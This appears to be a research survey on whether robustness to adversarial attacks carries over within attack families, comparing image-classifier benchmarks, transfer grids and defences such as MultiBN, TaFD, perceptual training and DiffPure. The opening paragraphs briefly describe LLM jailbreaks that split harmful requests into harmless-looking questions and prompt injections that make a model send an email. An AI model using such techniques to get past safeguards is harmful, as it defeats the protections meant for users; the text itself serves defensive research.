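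Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to defend against than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid certain content in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that people can express the same harmful knowledge in many ways, or split a request into questions that each look harmless. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement against the worst attacks.

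Their objection applies less to malware. Researchers can run an altered program to see whether it still works, and check whether the detector flags it. Prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a language model reads, often have a definite aim too, such as making the model send an email. An evaluator can check whether it did. But the attacker's choices are unlimited in both cases.

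## Does robustness carry over within a family of attacks?

A taxonomy is useful to a defender if knowing one attack in a family helps against others that the defender has not seen. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Attacks in the same family exploit a common weakness.
2. Protection against one attack in a family carries over to the others.
3. A defender can act on a family without knowing which exact attack will come.
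4. New attacks mostly fall into known families.

The premises can fail separately. For example, two attacks may exploit the same weakness, but training against one may make a network robust only to the traces that attack leaves. For the families to be useful to a defender, protection must also carry over better within them than between them. If training against warped images protected a network just as well against recoloured ones, a defender would gain nothing from knowing that an attack is a warp.

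### The transfer grid

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measured carry-over with a grid of accuracies, in which each row is a network trained against one attack and each column is an attack used to test it. The 32 attacks were five types, each at six or seven strengths. Three types added pixel noise with a limited L-infinity, L2 or L1 norm (the L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes). The other two changed JPEG coefficients or warped the image elastically.

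The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. For each training image, they picked a random wrong class as the target and a random attack strength up to a set maximum. The test attacks ran for more steps than the training attacks, usually 50 instead of 10, to give the search time to find damaging changes.

Training against strong elastic warping, with a limit of 4 or more, generally raised accuracy against warps that strong but lowered it against every other type of attack. A test at a single strength could not have revealed this. Mismatched ranges of strengths can also mislead. When Kang and colleagues deliberately used them, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full grid.

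A transfer grid could also produce families from data, without anyone deciding in advance which attacks are alike. One way is to calculate how much of the possible protection against attack B a network gains by training on attack A:

T(A → B) = (accuracy on B after training on A − accuracy on B with ordinary training) / (accuracy on B after training on B − accuracy on B with ordinary training)

Suppose an ordinary network scores 10% against B, a network trained on B scores 60%, and a network trained on A scores 50%. Training on A adds 40 points and training on B adds 50, so T is 40/50, or 0.8, and training on A gives 80% of the benefit of training on B. A value of 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means that training on A lowers the score against B, as with strong elastic training. A family would be a group of attacks with high values of T in both directions.

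Families found this way might not match those based on mechanism, and they might not divide neatly, because robustness to attack A can carry over to attack B without the reverse being true. Kang and colleagues used their grid to compare attack types rather than to derive families, for which five types would have been too few.

### Testing pixel-noise training on other attacks

The same researchers then built the first version of ImageNet-UA, the benchmark that Kaufmann and colleagues later revised. They trained 48 networks, each against one of eight attacks, and introduced a score called Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR). For a network M and an attack A at six strengths,

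UAR(A) = 100 × Σ Acc(A, εₖ, M) / Σ ATA(A, εₖ), with both sums over k = 1 to 6

Acc is the network's accuracy at strength εₖ. ATA is the best accuracy at that strength among networks trained against A, which measures how hard the attack is to resist. For elastic warping, the ATA values are 85.9%, 83.2%, 78.1%, 75.6%, 57.0% and 22.5%, which add up to 402.3. A network that scored 80%, 70%, 40%, 20%, 5% and 0% would total 215 and have a UAR of 53.4.

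The mUAR is the mean UAR for L1 noise, elastic warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise. The table shows some of the results, with strengths in brightness steps.

| Trained against | Accuracy on unaltered images | UAR for L-infinity noise | Mean score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, strength 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, strength 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
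| L-infinity, strength 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, strength 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity 16 and L2 4,800 together | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

The mean score peaked at 42.3 for L-infinity training and 50.7 for L2 training. As L-infinity training got stronger, robustness to L-infinity noise kept improving for a while after the mean score began to fall. A developer who tested only that noise would therefore have chosen a network with less protection against other attacks. Training on both norms together took twice as much computation as L2 training but raised the best mean score by only 0.2.

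In these results, robustness carried over considerably between attacks that most taxonomies would separate. L2 training substantially improved robustness to elastic warping, snow and Gabor noise, but not to fog. The mean score somewhat overstates protection against unrelated attacks because it also includes L1 noise, which is closely related to the training attacks. Even the best mean score was far below what specialised training achieved, where the highest UAR for each attack was above 80.

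Adding a second attack to the training could also reduce protection against the first. A network trained only on elastic warps of strength 8 had a UAR of 91 for elastic warping and 31 for L-infinity noise. Adding L-infinity noise of strength 16 to the training lowered the UAR for elastic warping to 43 and raised the UAR for L-infinity noise to 69.

### Robustness without norm-bounded training

The 2023 version of ImageNet-UA replaced UAR with a simpler measure called Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2), the average accuracy against eight attacks at medium strength:

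UA2 = (1/8) × Σ Acc(A, ε_A, f), summed over the eight attacks A

Here f is the network and ε_A is the strength chosen for attack A. Unlike UAR, this measure does not adjust for how hard each attack is to resist.

An ordinary ResNet-50 had a UA2 (average accuracy across eight attacks) of 1.6%, compared with 10.0% after L-infinity training and 13.9% after L2 training. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack, on which the L2-trained network scored 39.7% and the L-infinity-trained network 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, the L2-trained network averaged 10.2% and the L-infinity-trained network 10.4%. In the 2019 grid, the advantage of L2 training was broader and included elastic warping.

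Some large networks without any adversarial training did better than a smaller network that had it. ConvNeXt-V2-large had a UA2 of 19.2%, almost twice that of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50, although L-infinity noise reduced ConvNeXt-V2-large's accuracy to zero. ConvNeXt-V2-large is also newer and larger than ResNet-50, so the networks differ in more than their training. A ConvNeXt-base network with L-infinity training scored 22.3%, while an ordinarily trained ConvNeXt of about the same size scored 9.7%, so the training did help when the architecture was similar.

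DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, had the highest UA2 at 27.7%. It also seemed somewhat resistant to L-infinity noise, scoring 15.3% under PGD at 4/255, but its accuracy fell to 0.0% under AutoAttack's stronger attacks. The benchmark's eight attacks also rely on PGD, so a better search might lower DINOv2's score on them too.

The results for individual attacks are more informative than the averages. The table compares two networks that had no adversarial training with two that were trained against L-infinity noise.

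| Attack | DINOv2 | Vision transformer, L-infinity training | ConvNeXt-V2-large | ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 14.3% | 52.6% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Wood | 39.7% | 47.2% | 34.4% | 47.9% |
| Snow | 14.2% | 27.1% | 4.0% | 30.2% |
| Elastic | 42.6% | 26.3% | 39.1% | 23.8% |
| Glitch | 17.7% | 13.8% | 21.4% | 12.9% |
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2% | 8.1% | 16.1% | 2.5% |
| Pixel | 17.2% | 11.9% | 15.5% | 9.7% |
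| Gabor | 29.9% | 19.5% | 23.1% | 12.8% |

In both pairs, the network with L-infinity training did better against the same three attacks (JPEG, Wood and Snow) and worse against the other five. These three do not share a mechanism, and the other five include Gabor noise and Kaleidoscope, which cover the image with patterns as Wood does. Two pairs of networks that also differ in design and training data are too few to establish a family, but they show how grouping attacks by whether robustness carries over between them could produce different families from grouping them by mechanism.

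Attacks that share a mechanism may exploit different weaknesses. L2 training made a ResNet-50 more robust to the optimised attacks but lowered its average accuracy against the same attacks with random parameters from 55.2% to 43.2%. Part of that fall reflects the network's lower accuracy on unaltered images. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, raised accuracy against the random versions to 59.9% but left it at 4.8% against the optimised ones. A developer therefore cannot rely on robustness to ordinary snow to protect a model against snow that an attacker has optimised.

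Several training methods did better than training on a single norm:

- **PixMix**, which mixes extra patterns into training pictures, raised UA2 on CIFAR-10 from 37.3% to 45.1% when added to L-infinity training at 4/255. At 8/255, UA2 rose from 41.4% to 47.4%.
- **Meta Noise Generation**, which learns what noise to add while training against several norms, scored 51.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 39.8% for L-infinity training.
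- **Perceptual adversarial training**, which limits the training attack by a perceptual distance, scored 26.2% on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 25.0% for the best network trained on one norm. A penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised this to 29.5%.

None of these methods used the eight test attacks in training, so their gains are evidence that robustness carries over broadly to new attacks. This helps defenders but does not depend on sorting attacks into families.

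### What the defender knows in advance

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three situations by comparing the attacks a network will face with those its developer can use in training. With full knowledge, the two sets are the same. With partial knowledge, they partly overlap, as when a developer trains on some of the attacks but has to expect others. With no knowledge, they have nothing in common, as when the developer trains against faint noise and the attacker uses only patches.

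The benchmark tests 16 CIFAR-10 networks, all with partial or no knowledge, against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in total. The types include three norms, two JPEG attacks, the stAdv and Elastic warps, the ReColorAdv colour attack, and an attack with a limit on perceptual distance. For each attack P, a competitiveness ratio compares the accuracy of the tested network h with that of a small network trained specifically against P:

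CR(P) = 100 × acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

If the specialised network scores 60% and the tested network 45%, the ratio is 75. The best average ratio among the 16 networks was 67.76, but the best worst-case ratio was 3.30. The specialised network cannot score above 100%, so every tested network was at most 3.3% accurate against at least one attack, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes.

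The network with the best average was trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity noise with additional data. The three networks with the best worst-case ratios ranked fourth to sixth by average and had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images. A developer must therefore choose between preparing for a typical attack and preparing for an attacker who can look for the weakest point.

The two warping attacks, Elastic and stAdv, were generally the hardest to resist. The best average ratio against Elastic was 38.48, from a network trained on L-infinity noise, and the best against stAdv was 50.35, from one trained with a perceptual limit. None of the 16 networks was trained on warps, so the leaderboard shows that other kinds of training protect poorly against them, but not whether training on one warp protects against another.

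### Why protection against two attacks can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, showed that resisting different attacks can require different features. They studied a simple artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature, x₀, usually equals the class. Each of d weak features equals the class times a small constant η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

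If d is 10,000 and η is 0.02, a simple classifier can use only x₀, or it can add up the weak features. For class +1, their sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100. The sum has the right sign about 97.7% of the time.

An L-infinity attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.04. This barely affects x₀, but it can shift the total of the weak features by 10,000 × 0.04 = 400, from an average of 200 to −200. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can turn x₀ from +1 to −1, but can shift the weak features' total by at most 2. Each option therefore resists one attack and fails against the other.

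Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer. They also proved a nearly identical result for L-infinity noise combined with rotations and shifts. A rotation or shift can hide x₀ among the weak features, so a classifier that depends on finding x₀ in its usual place fails.

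The proof is a serious problem for the premise that attacks in the same family exploit a common weakness. L1 and L-infinity noise both add numbers to pixels, and most taxonomies class both as norm-bounded attacks, yet in this task they exploit opposite weaknesses. Real images are more complicated than this task, and Tramèr and Boneh do not present the proof as evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable.

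The conflict was milder in real networks. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on L-infinity noise reached 71.0% accuracy under that noise, and one trained on L1 noise reached 66.2% under L1 noise. A third network, trained on whichever noise was more damaging for each image, correctly labelled 61.1% of images under both, about five points below the best that could be expected without a trade-off. The L-infinity network correctly labelled only 16.4% under both, so little of its protection carried over to L1 noise, while the L1 network kept 53.4% accuracy under L-infinity noise.

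Combining the attacks also lowered accuracy more for some pairs than for others. When an attacker could mix reduced amounts of both kinds of noise, accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%. For networks trained on L-infinity noise and rotations with shifts, the same kind of mixture lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on handwritten digits. A network that is robust to each of two families may therefore not be robust to an attack that combines them.

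Robustness sometimes only appears to carry over. A network trained on L-infinity noise on handwritten digits resisted L1 and L2 attacks that followed gradients, but failed against attacks that used only its final decisions. It had learned to ignore pixel values below the training limit. Most pixels in these images are black, so small changes to them had no effect and gave gradient-based attacks no useful gradient. A transfer grid made only with such attacks would have wrongly shown that the network was robust to L1 and L2 changes.

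### Comparing transfer within and between families

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) comes closer to testing the first two premises. It trains each network on one attack and then tests it against twelve. The table shows results for six of the twelve attacks, for networks trained without the paper's additional regularisation.

| Trained against | Unaltered | L2 | L-infinity | stAdv | Elastic | ReColorAdv | JPEG |
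|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 62.9% | 33.9% | 67.5% |
| L-infinity | 84.5% | 81.7% | 58.4% | 43.5% | 63.9% | 67.8% | 65.4% |
| stAdv | 83.3% | 77.6% | 1.5% | 69.8% | 70.3% | 13.4% | 49.9% |

If warps are a family, training on stAdv should help against Elastic. The stAdv-trained network scored 70.3% against Elastic, 6.4 points more than the L-infinity-trained network, but did worse than that network against all ten attacks that were not warps. Regularisation changed the Elastic scores of the L2- and L-infinity-trained networks by only a few points, to between 61.3% and 64.6%, so stAdv training's advantage is probably real. This is the clearest sign that protection carries over better within a family, but it comes from one pair of attacks. Training on pixel noise also gave almost as much protection against Elastic.

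The results for pixel noise give less support to the usual families. The L-infinity-trained network did well against L2 noise, but the L2-trained network scored only 7.6% against L-infinity noise. L-infinity training also worked better against recolouring than against stAdv, possibly because ReColorAdv limits how far each colour can change, much as an L-infinity limit restricts each pixel. The L2-trained network was more accurate on unaltered images, which suggests that it trained on a weaker attack. This may also explain why L2 training did not generalise better than L-infinity training here, although it did in ImageNet-UA.

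Further experiments by Dai and colleagues count against treating warps as one family. They varied the size, training time and training data of networks trained with a perceptual limit. Larger networks tended to do better in the worst case against stAdv and ReColorAdv, while smaller ones did better against Elastic and the remaining attacks. Longer training generally helped against stAdv but hurt against Elastic. Additional data made networks markedly worse against stAdv and ReColorAdv but better against noise and JPEG attacks. On network size and additional data, stAdv behaved more like ReColorAdv, a colour attack, than like Elastic, the other warp. Both stAdv and ReColorAdv use a smoothness penalty during the search, which may matter more than whether the attacker moves pixels or changes their colours.

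Carry-over is easier to find among very similar attacks. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that a defence trained only against PGD raised the large DINOv2 model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 1.8% to 60.1%. AutoAttack searches more effectively for the same kind of pixel noise, so this is transfer within a narrow family. But the researchers apparently made the attack images using the original model, so an attacker who targeted the defended model directly might do better.

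*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a detector that was trained on the fast gradient sign method and identified images from other gradient-based attacks with an average accuracy of 99.80%. Its macro-F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms in each class, was 99.25% on those attacks but 84.39% on TIPIM, which the paper treats as a physical attack. Detection is easier than correct classification because a detector can use traces of the attack without recognising the object.

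*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found little or no carry-over between more distant attacks. It compares PGD's pixel noise with MalGuise, which makes a few changes to a program while preserving its structure. Training against MalGuise gave no protection against PGD in any of five time periods. Training against PGD did not reliably help against MalGuise, and a larger PGD limit did not reliably work better than a smaller one.

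None of these studies defined families in advance, trained on several members of each, and compared transfer within and between families. The closest results come from grids designed for other purposes, which contain too few related attacks to separate the effect of a family from the peculiarities of one pair of attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) trained networks on norm-bounded noise and 18 other attacks together. Giving more weight to norm-bounded noise in training improved robustness to that noise but reduced robustness to the other attacks, while overall robustness stayed about the same. The paper suggests finer attack categories as future work, to show which kinds of robustness conflict and which reinforce each other.

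## Defences designed around families of attacks

The third premise is that a defender can prepare for a family of attacks without knowing which exact attack will come, and the fourth is that new attacks mostly fall into known families. Two defences, MultiBN and TaFD, rely on both premises. They sort each input by type of attack and process each type differently. Other defences try to resist unknown attacks without sorting inputs by type.

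### A branch for each type of attack

Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, designed MultiBN for networks that recognise actions in videos. Training one network on several attacks at once usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs, and they blamed this mainly on batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer rescales the values inside a network to a standard average and spread:

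z = γ · (a − μ) / σ + β

Here a is the incoming value, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the layer estimated during training, and γ and β are learned parameters. Suppose the incoming value averages 2 on clean videos and 6 on attacked ones. A layer trained on equal numbers of both estimates a mean of 4, which is wrong for both.

MultiBN has three versions of every normalisation layer, called branches. One is for clean videos, one for norm-bounded attacks and one for physically realisable attacks, which imitate something an attacker could do to a real object, such as adding a sticker. The branches share all the network's other parameters, so the extra branches add little to its size.

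1. A smaller network, the picker, scores how well the video fits each of the three types.
2. A formula turns the scores into weights ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ that add up to 1. Ideally, one weight is close to 1.
3. At each normalisation layer, the main network combines the outputs of the branches in those proportions: ẑ = ρ₁z₁ + ρ₂z₂ + ρ₃z₃.
4. The main network labels the action.

Because the weights are differentiable, the developer can train both networks together, and a white-box attacker can follow the gradient through the picker.

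Lo and Patel trained MultiBN on clean videos and one attack from each group. The norm-bounded attack was PGD, with changes of up to 4/255. The physical attack was rectangular occlusion, which fills a 30×30-pixel square in each 112×112 frame with optimised noise. They held back two attacks for testing. Adversarial framing puts optimised noise in a ten-pixel border, and they expected it to resemble occlusion. Their own salt-and-pepper attack changes 100 random pixels per frame by any amount, and they expected it to resemble PGD.

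### How MultiBN handled the two new attacks

The table compares MultiBN with three methods that train on several attacks without separate branches. One minimises the average loss over the attacks, one trains on the most damaging attack for each input, and one picks the most damaging kind of change at each step of the search for an adversarial example. UCF-101 and HMDB-51 are video datasets.

| Data and network | New attack | MultiBN | Average loss | Worst attack | Worst step |
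|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, ResNeXt-101 | Framing | 44.3% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 1.6% |
| UCF-101, ResNeXt-101 | Salt-and-pepper | 53.7% | 49.6% | 49.4% | 56.0% |
| UCF-101, Wide ResNet-50 | Framing | 48.1% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| UCF-101, Wide ResNet-50 | Salt-and-pepper | 56.7% | 57.2% | 39.2% | 61.1% |
| HMDB-51, ResNeXt-101 | Framing | 7.8% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| HMDB-51, ResNeXt-101 | Salt-and-pepper | 29.9% | 26.2% | 30.3% | 31.2% |
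| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Framing | 66.7% | 60.5% | 54.6% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Salt-and-pepper | 60.9% | 67.8% | 73.6% | 59.6% |

MultiBN did best against framing in all four settings, sometimes by a wide margin, but at least one of the simpler methods beat it against salt-and-pepper noise in every setting.

Networks trained on a single attack did even better on the new attack from the same group. On UCF-101, a ResNeXt-101 trained only on PGD scored 67.1% against salt-and-pepper noise, and one trained only on occlusion scored 54.0% against framing. But the PGD-trained network scored 0.6% against framing, and the occlusion-trained one scored 17.6% against salt-and-pepper noise. MultiBN has the advantage of keeping much of both kinds of protection in one network.

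Protection carried over in only one direction within the physical group. A network trained on framing scored 80.5% against framing but 3.9% against occlusion, so a defender who chose framing to represent the group would have had almost no protection against occlusion.

Lo and Patel also tested whether the branch they expected to handle each new attack best actually did. They chose the branch by hand and let the attacker target it. Accuracy under framing was 57.0% in the physical branch, 5.9% in the clean branch and 1.9% in the norm-bounded branch. Under salt-and-pepper noise, it was 60.4% in the norm-bounded branch and below 27% in the other two. This is direct evidence for the third premise, since the most accurate branch for each attack had been trained on a different attack from the same group. When the picker chose the branch, accuracy fell to 44.3% for framing and 53.7% for salt-and-pepper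 noise.

The evidence for the fourth premise is weaker. The picker has only three possible answers, so it assigns every new attack to an existing group, however unusual. Both new attacks also apply PGD to a chosen set of pixels, much as occlusion does. The experiments included no warps or colour changes.

The name "norm-bounded" is also a poor guide to what belongs in that group. Salt-and-pepper noise is included because it satisfies an L0 limit, changing only 100 pixels per frame. But occlusion changes at most 900 pixels and framing 4,080, so they satisfy L0 limits too. Salt-and-pepper noise probably behaves like PGD because it scatters its changes over the whole frame. A defender who sorted attacks by the formal definition alone could not have predicted which branch would work.

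### Groups based on frequency

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) uses an algorithm to find groups of attacks. The method relies on the fact that different attacks change different frequencies in an image. Pixel noise mostly changes fine detail (high frequencies), while a colour shift mostly changes broad patterns (low frequencies).

They also give a mathematical reason for treating the two kinds of attack separately. The gradient g of the loss measures how sensitive the network's loss is to small changes in each direction. To tell classes apart, the network needs some sensitivity in a useful direction u, written as g · u ≥ C. The shortest gradient that meets this condition has length C / ‖u‖. If the network must also ignore small colour changes, g must be perpendicular to the colour directions, and its length must be at least C divided by the distance from u to the subspace those directions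 span.

For example, let u = (0.6, 0.8) and C = 1, with the colour direction along the first axis. The shortest gradient is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If the network must ignore colour, the shortest gradient is (0, 1.25), which has length 1.25, so the network is 25% more sensitive to small L2 noise in the worst direction. The argument applies only to very small changes and assumes that the useful direction partly overlaps with colour.

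TaFD works in four steps.

1. For each training attack, it measures how the energy of the altered images is spread over low, middle and high frequencies, for brightness and colour separately. A running average of these measurements serves as the attack's profile.
2. It sorts similar profiles into a fixed number of groups. It repeats the sorting every 50 training steps and matches the new groups to the old ones so that their numbering stays stable.
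3. A small classifier learns to predict the group from the image.
4. At several points in the main network, the image's features pass through a frequency mask and a set of filters reserved for the predicted group.

Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, using seven attacks, two with pixel noise and five with colour changes. TaFD's average accuracy against the seven attacks was 26.0% with one group, 29.7% with two, 31.9% with six and 31.5% with seven. Ordinary training on all seven attacks gave 25.6%.

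The training attacks were the same for every number of groups, so more varied training cannot explain the gain. But six groups are hardly families when there are only seven attacks, because five of the groups must contain a single attack unless one is empty. The version with two groups is closer to a real taxonomy, and it gained 3.7 points, compared with 5.9 for the version with six.

A further test removed the frequency processing but kept the groups and their separate filters. The result was 29.4%, so a little over half the gain came from the separate filters. Another test removed the step that keeps the numbering stable. The result was 18.1%, well below the result with no groups, because filters reserved for one type of attack kept receiving others.

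Separate normalisation layers were not enough for this mix of attacks. Gated batch normalisation, a design similar to MultiBN, averaged 9.7% in the same test, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the filters that its branches still share. TaFD did not always score highest. On Tiny-ImageNet, another image collection, its ResNet-34 averaged 12.2%, behind ordinary joint training at 13.5% and the best method at 14.1%.

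TaFD's results cannot support the fourth premise, because every attack in the tests also appeared in training. In a plot of frequency measurements for five attacks, each attack formed its own cluster, including L-infinity and L2 noise, which most taxonomies group together. This suggests that a new attack might also form its own cluster instead of joining an existing one. The plot is weak evidence, though, because the plotting method, t-SNE, can exaggerate the gaps between clusters.

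### Three defences that do not sort attacks

**Perceptual adversarial training.** Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the Lp limit in adversarial training with a limit on a learned perceptual distance, LPIPS. To compute it, a developer runs two images through a trained network and compares the strength of the features in its layers:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

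Here φ(x) is the list of all feature strengths for image x, after scaling. If two images had the lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the distance d between them would be √0.08, or about 0.28. The training attack searches for the highest-loss image within distance ε of the original. In practice it maximises the loss minus a penalty, λ · max(0, d − ε), which is zero when d is at most ε.

To check the measure, the researchers showed people pairs of images, one after the other for a second each, and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven attacks at several strengths, the average distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. The SCOOTER study found much weaker agreement for similar measures, but it looked at individual images instead of averages, and at much larger changes.

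**Variation regularisation.** Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, added a penalty to adversarial training. For each image, it measures how far apart an attacker can push the network's outputs h for two permitted versions of that image:

V(h, N) = average over images x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

N(x) is the set of images the attacker may make from x. If the network gives one version the scores (3, 1) and another (6, 5), it assigns both to the first class, but the distance between the two sets of scores is √(9 + 16) = 5. The penalty pushes the network to give both versions similar scores.

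Dai and colleagues proved that the loss under a new attack exceeds the loss under the training attack by at most a constant times the variation under the new attack. The developer can measure variation only under the training attack, so the method depends on a link between that and variation under the new attack. They proved that this link exists for Lp attacks when the features are linear, and measurements on trained networks fitted the same pattern for L2 and L-infinity noise. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that it is unclear whether the link holds for neural networks in general.

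**Diffusion purification.** DiffPure (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*) leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans its input by adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model. Nie and colleagues proved that the added noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike, but too much noise also erases the object. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best noise setting was 0.075 for L-infinity perturbations, 0.1 for L2 perturbations and 0.15 for the stAdv warp. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the same trade-off on ImageNet, where more noise generally improved robustness but lowered accuracy on clean images.

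### Results on attacks absent from training

The three defences have comparable results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. "All four" is the share of images that a network classified correctly under every attack in the table.

| Defence | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | stAdv | ReColorAdv | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on L-infinity noise | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
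| Training on the worst of the four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual training | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |
| Perceptual training with variation penalty | 72.5% | 29.4% | 35.1% | 61.8% | 70.7% | 28.8% |
| DiffPure, as tested in 2022 | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% | not reported | not reported |

Perceptual training gave higher accuracy under all four attacks together than training on those attacks, and took about a quarter of the time, but it was much less accurate on unaltered images. A variant that measured distance with the network being trained kept 82.4% accuracy on unaltered images, but its accuracy under all four attacks was 21.9%, almost the same as that from training on them. On 100 ImageNet classes, the best perceptually trained network had 32.5% accuracy under five attacks together, compared with 12.3% for L2 training.

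These attacks were only partly new to the perceptually trained networks. Dai and colleagues point out that the perceptual attack is stronger than the others and that its permitted set contains a large portion of theirs. In effect, perceptual training replaces several families with one large one, but that family still leaves some attacks out. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude patches from their threat model because people can see them, and Lo and Patel say that the protection does not extend to physically realisable attacks. A developer therefore still needs some classification of attacks to know what the defence does not cover.

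The variation penalty, which used no information about warps, helped most where training without it had left a network with almost no robustness. Adding the penalty to a ResNet-18 trained on L2 noise raised its accuracy from 0.8% to 34.4% when the attacker could use either that noise or stAdv, which warps images, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 88.5% to 85.2%. With L-infinity training, accuracy in the corresponding test rose from 4.4% to 18.6%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%.

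DiffPure's results looked the best, but later tests found it much less robust. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, attacked it with exact gradients through the entire denoising process. They ran 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity noise fell to 45.8%, from the 71.3% originally reported. Their own purifier, trained to turn noisy attacked images back into clean ones, was on average 4.4 points more robust than DiffPure.

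Other attacks avoid the changes that purifiers remove best. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that alters low frequencies, reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%. Some newer purifiers, including the one the paper proposes, held up substantially better. Nie and colleagues had already warned that DiffPure could not handle colour changes.

Researchers have also questioned whether purifiers remove attacks at all. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of the purifiers' robustness to randomness, which hides the most effective direction of attack. Consistent with this, Nie and colleagues found that accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9% when they made the denoising deterministic. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purifiers mostly smooth an attack's changes and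 rarely restore the original input. So DiffPure's success still depends heavily on the type of attack, even though its design assumes nothing about it.

### Combinations and later additions

Composite training prepares a network for several changes at once. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, which introduced the method for optimising the order of transformations, also trains networks on the resulting images. These combine pixel noise with changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. The developer must name the transformations and set a limit for each before training, so this defence depends on a list of families more directly than MultiBN does. It covers new mixtures of the listed changes but not attacks outside the list, such as patches.

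No list of attacks stays complete, and *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the need to retrain for each new threat as a main drawback of adversarial training. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* addresses this by fine-tuning an existing network whenever a new attack appears. Fine-tuning alone tends to weaken protection against earlier attacks, so the method reduces this loss by penalising the effect of attacks on the network's outputs, much like variation regularisation. It handles each new attack individually and does not group attacks into families.

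A grouped defence could in principle make such updates easier, because a developer could add a branch for a new family without changing the others. Neither Lo and Patel nor Xie and colleagues tested this. TaFD updates its attack profiles only during the first 10 of 75 passes through the training data, so a new attack would require at least some retraining. Even repeated updates may not be enough if the attacker also adapts, as Dunn and colleagues showed with a generator that they retuned after every round.

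### Imitating or mixing families

The main objection to grouped defences is that an attacker can make one type of attack look like another, so that the picker chooses the wrong branch, where the network is weak. MultiBN's own results show how low accuracy can fall, since a framing attack designed for the norm-bounded branch left only 1.9% accuracy.

Both papers tested attacks on the part of the defence that identifies the group. Lo and Patel had the attacker maximise the main network's loss plus λ times the picker's loss. Accuracy rose under all four attacks as λ moved away from zero, so the ordinary attack, where λ is zero, remained the strongest. Xie and colleagues ran a similar test on TaFD. The group classifier's accuracy fell almost to zero for L-infinity noise and ReColorAdv, but the main network's accuracy did not fall under any of the seven attacks.

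Xie and colleagues offer two explanations. First, to pass as another family, an attack has to take on that family's frequencies, which the receiving filters have learned to resist. Second, the attack's two aims compete, so a change that helps it fool the group classifier makes it less able to fool the main network.

These replies are reasonable but incomplete. An attacker who can target the picker can also ignore it, so the best attack that may target the picker cannot be weaker than the best ordinary one. If accuracy rises under such an attack, the search has failed to find the best one. A stronger test would choose a vulnerable branch first, optimise the input against it and then adjust the input until the picker selects that branch. Neither paper reports this test. MultiBN's attacks normally ran for only five steps, and attacks on TaFD had to approximate the gradient because its choice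 of filters is all-or-nothing. DiffPure's accuracy dropped under exact gradients, which is a reason for caution about both defences.

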